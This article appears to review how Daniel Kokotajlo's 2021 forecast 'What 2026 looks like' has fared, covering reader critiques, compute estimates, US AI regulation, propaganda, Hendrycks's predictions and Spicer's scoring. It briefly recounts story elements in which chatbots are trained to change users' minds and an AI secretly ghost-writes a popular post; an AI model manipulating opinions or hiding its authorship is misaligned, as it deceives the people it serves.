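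In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland's forecast had moved by a similar amount. The reasons for both changes included data on newly evaluated models and a switch to a newer version of the time-horizon measure from METR, a research group that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

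## What did early readers object to, and how do their objections look now?

Most of the first readers liked the story. Jessica Taylor, a former alignment researcher, called it good, concrete forecasting compared with what else was available. Ruby, a LessWrong moderator, curated the post on 11 August 2021, five days after it appeared, which brought it many more readers. Ruby explained that people usually discuss timelines as a percentage chance of some event by some year, while this post was specific enough to argue with even if most of it turned out to be false. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Kokotajlo had cross-posted the story as *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (2021), JP Addison especially liked the discussion of propaganda, whose predictions have since held up worst.

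Kokotajlo recalled in 2025 that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him the post seemed "about right". He remembered thinking that its predictions seemed less wild to insiders than to everyone else. If this four-year-old memory of what acquaintances said is accurate, some of the story's reputation for foresight comes from views that were already fairly ordinary inside two companies.

LessWrong's users judged the post again in the site's review of 2021, whose results came out in February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* reports that 238 people voted and that the story came ninth of the 149 posts with at least one review. Another of Kokotajlo's posts, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, came eighth. Each post won him $600, according to *Prizes for the 2021 Review*.

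### Comments that changed the text

Kokotajlo edited the post as comments came in. The day after posting, he learned that China already had a chatbot market worth $420 million a year, with ten million active users. He also learned that, according to one article, the global market was worth about $2 billion and would grow by 30% a year. He added these figures to the story's section on 2022 and predicted that growth would be faster. Katja Grace objected to the claim that most Americans get their news from Twitter, Reddit and the like, saying that many people over forty still relied on television, radio and print. Kokotajlo left the sentence in and added a note calling it "probably an exaggeration".

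A more important edit came after Rohin Shah described the story as qualitative in a draft summary of the post for his newsletter on alignment research. On 7 August, Kokotajlo responded by adding remarks about GDP and about the computation used in training. The GDP remarks are still qualitative. In the story's 2024, for example, any effect of AI on growth is "too small to detect".

The story estimated that the largest training run up to 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and later readers counted this among its best predictions. Kokotajlo appears to have added the estimate in this edit, which he made because a reader complained that the story had too few numbers. He did not label the sentence as an addition, but it covers what he said he was adding, and it is in brackets after a sentence that makes sense without it.

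### Were the models too small?

In *What 2026 looks like*, the biggest models of 2023 have about half a trillion parameters, less than three times as many as GPT-3 had in 2020. Two commenters, Avturchin and SoerenMind, thought this was too small a step for three years. The first evidence in their favour came in October 2021, two months after the post, when Microsoft and Nvidia announced a language model with 530 billion parameters.

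The step looks much bigger when measured in computation. A common rule of thumb for training a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

A token is a word or a piece of one. The rule gives about 17 trillion tokens for a model with half a trillion parameters and 5 × 10²⁵ training operations. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the story's model would be less than three times the size of GPT-3 but learn from more than fifty times as much data. Kokotajlo never spelled this out and may not have intended it, but Meta did something close to it in 2024. The largest version of Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

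Other companies increased the number of parameters much further by making their models sparse, so that each token passes through only a fraction of the network. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 post, noted that Nvidia's chief executive had shown a "GPT-MoE" (mixture of experts, the usual sparse design) with two trillion parameters that spring. The same commenter put GPT-4's ratio of active to total parameters at roughly 1 to 8, and the Chinese model Kimi K2's at about 1 to 30. At 1 to 8, a model with two trillion parameters uses only 250 billion of them for each token. Avturchin and SoerenMind were therefore right about total size, but half a trillion would be a high estimate of the parameters used for each token.

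### Why do governments do so little?

Governments in the story fight over chips and pass a patchwork of rules against propaganda, which they often enforce poorly. Zach Stein-Perlman asked why they do little else about AI. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't expect the United States to pass any notable AI safety rules by 2026.

Whether he was right depends on what counts as notable. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law regulating the most advanced models.

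Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cites both state laws as examples of transparency legislation. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* explains his reasoning that such laws come first because they produce the evidence for stricter ones, such as compulsory testing. A duty to disclose is probably a notable safety rule, since these are the first American statutes written for this purpose. If so, Kokotajlo was wrong about that, though he was right that the federal government would not bind the companies. Stein-Perlman's question was still a good one, because Kokotajlo's story describes at length how governments use AI but includes very little about what they do to the companies that build it.

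### The divided internet

The commenter steven0461 doubted that culture and the internet would divide as fast as they do in the story, where by 2026 most people stay inside one of four territories and adopt its opinions. This objection has held up best. In a 2025 comment, Kokotajlo conceded that "the thing with the Mormons totally didn't happen". He wondered whether Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Trump's creation of Truth Social meant things were "basically on track", but noted that plenty of left-wing users had stayed on Twitter.

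In the interview with Collier a year later, he was firmer and counted the prediction as a failure. He would have claimed a success if the split between X (formerly Twitter) and its rival Bluesky had gone much further. Collier also pointed out that AI drives the division in the story. Some people did move to platforms that matched their politics, but AI had little to do with it.

On propaganda itself, Kokotajlo said "I think I basically missed this", and that some had happened but less than he had feared. He has found it hard to explain why. His usual answer had been that governments, companies and campaigns were slower to misuse the technology than he expected, but he told Collier he was no longer sure of that. Another possibility was that he had extrapolated from the politics of 2021, when many technology companies openly leaned left and moderated accordingly. He expected them to use AI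 to do the same thing more effectively, and their opponents to build spaces of their own. Instead, moderation of this kind went out of fashion, and some of the companies came to support Trump. (The story also mentions, in passing, "Harris' election" in 2024.)

There was also a technical obstacle. To reward a chatbot for changing minds, as companies do in the story, a company has to measure whether a user's opinion has really changed, and doing that quickly enough to train on the result is very hard. In the story, each territory's chatbots settle on different moral and political opinions, but Collier added that developers had struggled to give their models a distinct political slant at all. A Chinese developer had told her that the Communist Party's line was a crude outer layer on models whose underlying views came from much the same training data as everyone else's.

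Kokotajlo still thinks AI propaganda may be as big as he predicted without anyone realising, since people who run bot farms don't publish papers about them, but he also thinks its effect may be negligible. That uncertainty fits the evidence on covert influence. It doesn't extend to his prediction about the internet's four territories, because a division that most people live inside would be easy to see.

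### Hendrycks's rival list

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, replied to the post with a list of his own predictions. Each could be right or wrong independently of the others, and several concerned tests with a clear result, so they were much easier to check than most of the story.

His prediction about the bar exam, the test for American lawyers, held up well. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says AI passed it in March 2023. Hendrycks was wrong about MATH, a set of competition problems he had helped compile. The best language models of 2021 scored under 10% on it. MATH soon stopped being much of a test, as systems built on language models reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold a year later.

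Hendrycks also made a prediction about hacking for 2026, and the subject, at least, has proved relevant. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, wrote that Mozilla had used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Kokotajlo's story has nothing comparable about computer security.

Kokotajlo had challenged future critics to produce a rival story written in 2021. Hendrycks's list isn't a story, because it doesn't describe how one year leads to the next. But he wrote it at the time, without hindsight, and made predictions that anyone could check later.

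### Scoring the story

The first systematic attempt came in February 2025, when Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far*, went through the chapters for 2022 to 2024 and picked out 35 predictions. Jonny Spicer gave each a mark for correctness (0 for clearly wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, 2 for clearly right) and another for difficulty, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something no trend pointed to. The counts for each year were:

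| Spicer's verdict | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions marked | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

Spicer's own totals of 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong don't match the yearly figures, and with the 19 right they add up to 33, not 35. His reported average correctness, 1.43 out of 2, is also a little higher than the 1.34 that the yearly figures give. Neither error changes the overall result much. Slightly more than half of the predictions were right, and the share fell from seven in nine for 2022 to seven in sixteen for 2024, as one would expect of a story in which each year builds on the last.

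Spicer spent only about an hour on the marking, relied mostly on intuition and occasionally looked something up. He changed several marks after showing them to Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland, who did not check them all carefully or endorse every one. Spicer also multiplied correctness by difficulty to get a "smartness" score, which averaged 3.37 out of 10. Isaac Asimov had scored 2.50 under the same scheme in an earlier report on futurists by the research firm Arb. The comparison is unfair, as Spicer said, because Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average. The scheme also favors bold forecasters, because a far-fetched prediction scores highly if it comes true and zero, like any other wrong prediction, if it doesn't.

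Readers disagreed even about the predictions that Spicer considered the best and worst. Spicer named the prediction that hype would fade in 2024 as one of the two worst, but a commenter replied that it seemed "completely on the money". Spicer ranked the prediction that nobody would train anything substantially bigger in 2024 as one of the three most impressive. Collier listed it among the things that didn't happen, since companies did train some bigger models that year.

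Spicer's three favourites also included the estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but he compared it with a model called V3, which was trained with less than a tenth as many (3.5 × 10²⁴). A commenter suggested Grok-2 instead, which used 3 × 10²⁵. Grok-2 is a better comparison because the estimate was for the largest training run, and Kokotajlo's figure is within a factor of two of it.

The third favourite was the prediction that sales in 2023 would repay the cost of training within about a year. Collier agreed. Training runs did cost more than $100 million, and OpenAI's revenue was running at over $2 billion a year by the end of 2023. She added that few people were saying this in 2021.

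In the same interview, Kokotajlo judged the main line of the story favourably. He thought he had correctly predicted each step from text predictors to agents, and roughly when it would happen. He was also pleased with his prediction that AI assistants would arrive in 2026. If anything, he thought he had underestimated how far AI would spread, because the story gave chatbots hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026 and he put the real figure in the billions. In the story, an AI secretly writes most of a popular LessWrong post in 2025, but he did not think this had happened.

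Kokotajlo accepted that he had been wrong about the new chip factories that ease the shortage in the story's 2024. Spicer found that seven factories had opened between 2022 and 2024, of which only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none the most advanced kind. Collier said that the shortage had got worse, particularly for high-bandwidth memory. She suggested that people who expect fast progress in AI tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed that he had this tendency in general, since he had not predicted robots everywhere and had been pessimistic about self-driving cars. One wrong forecast about factories doesn't establish a habit, but it was the story's main prediction of rapid change in the physical world.

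The story wrongly predicted that developers would create AI agents by training language models on games, starting with Diplomacy in 2025. Companies instead trained their agents by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and web research, and Kokotajlo told Collier that this part of his forecast was "totally wrong". Meta's Cicero did play Diplomacy at a good human level in 2022, three years earlier than in the story, but it didn't lead to a general assistant. Kokotajlo recalls that Cicero did well only because its opponents didn't know they were playing a machine, and that they could probably have tricked it out of its resources if they had known.

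Skill at games then came as a by-product. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review of one forecaster's predictions for the year, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months, and that the newer Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. The prediction had specified that the model would not be specially fine-tuned for the game. Kokotajlo had foreseen both general agents and language models that play games, but he expected game-playing to lead to general agents, and the reverse happened.

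In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote "He got it all right", then immediately listed three exceptions. One was propaganda, and the other two were dates. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in 2024 as in the story, and AI succeeded at the game Diplomacy earlier than the story predicted. Cleo Nardo drew a more useful distinction in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, posted on 1 December 2026. Nardo checked the story claim by claim and found that the technical forecasts had held up but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones had not. Spicer had formed the same impression from the earlier chapters.

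The pattern holds, but less neatly than Nardo's two lists suggest. The list of errors contains only propaganda, censorship, persuasion and the split internet, and leaves out the chip factories and the training on games. The list of successes includes chatbots that talk about their feelings while companies shape what they say. That forecast is at least as much cultural as technical, and Kokotajlo marked it as partly wrong. His geopolitical forecast of a chip conflict between the United States and China came true sooner than he expected.
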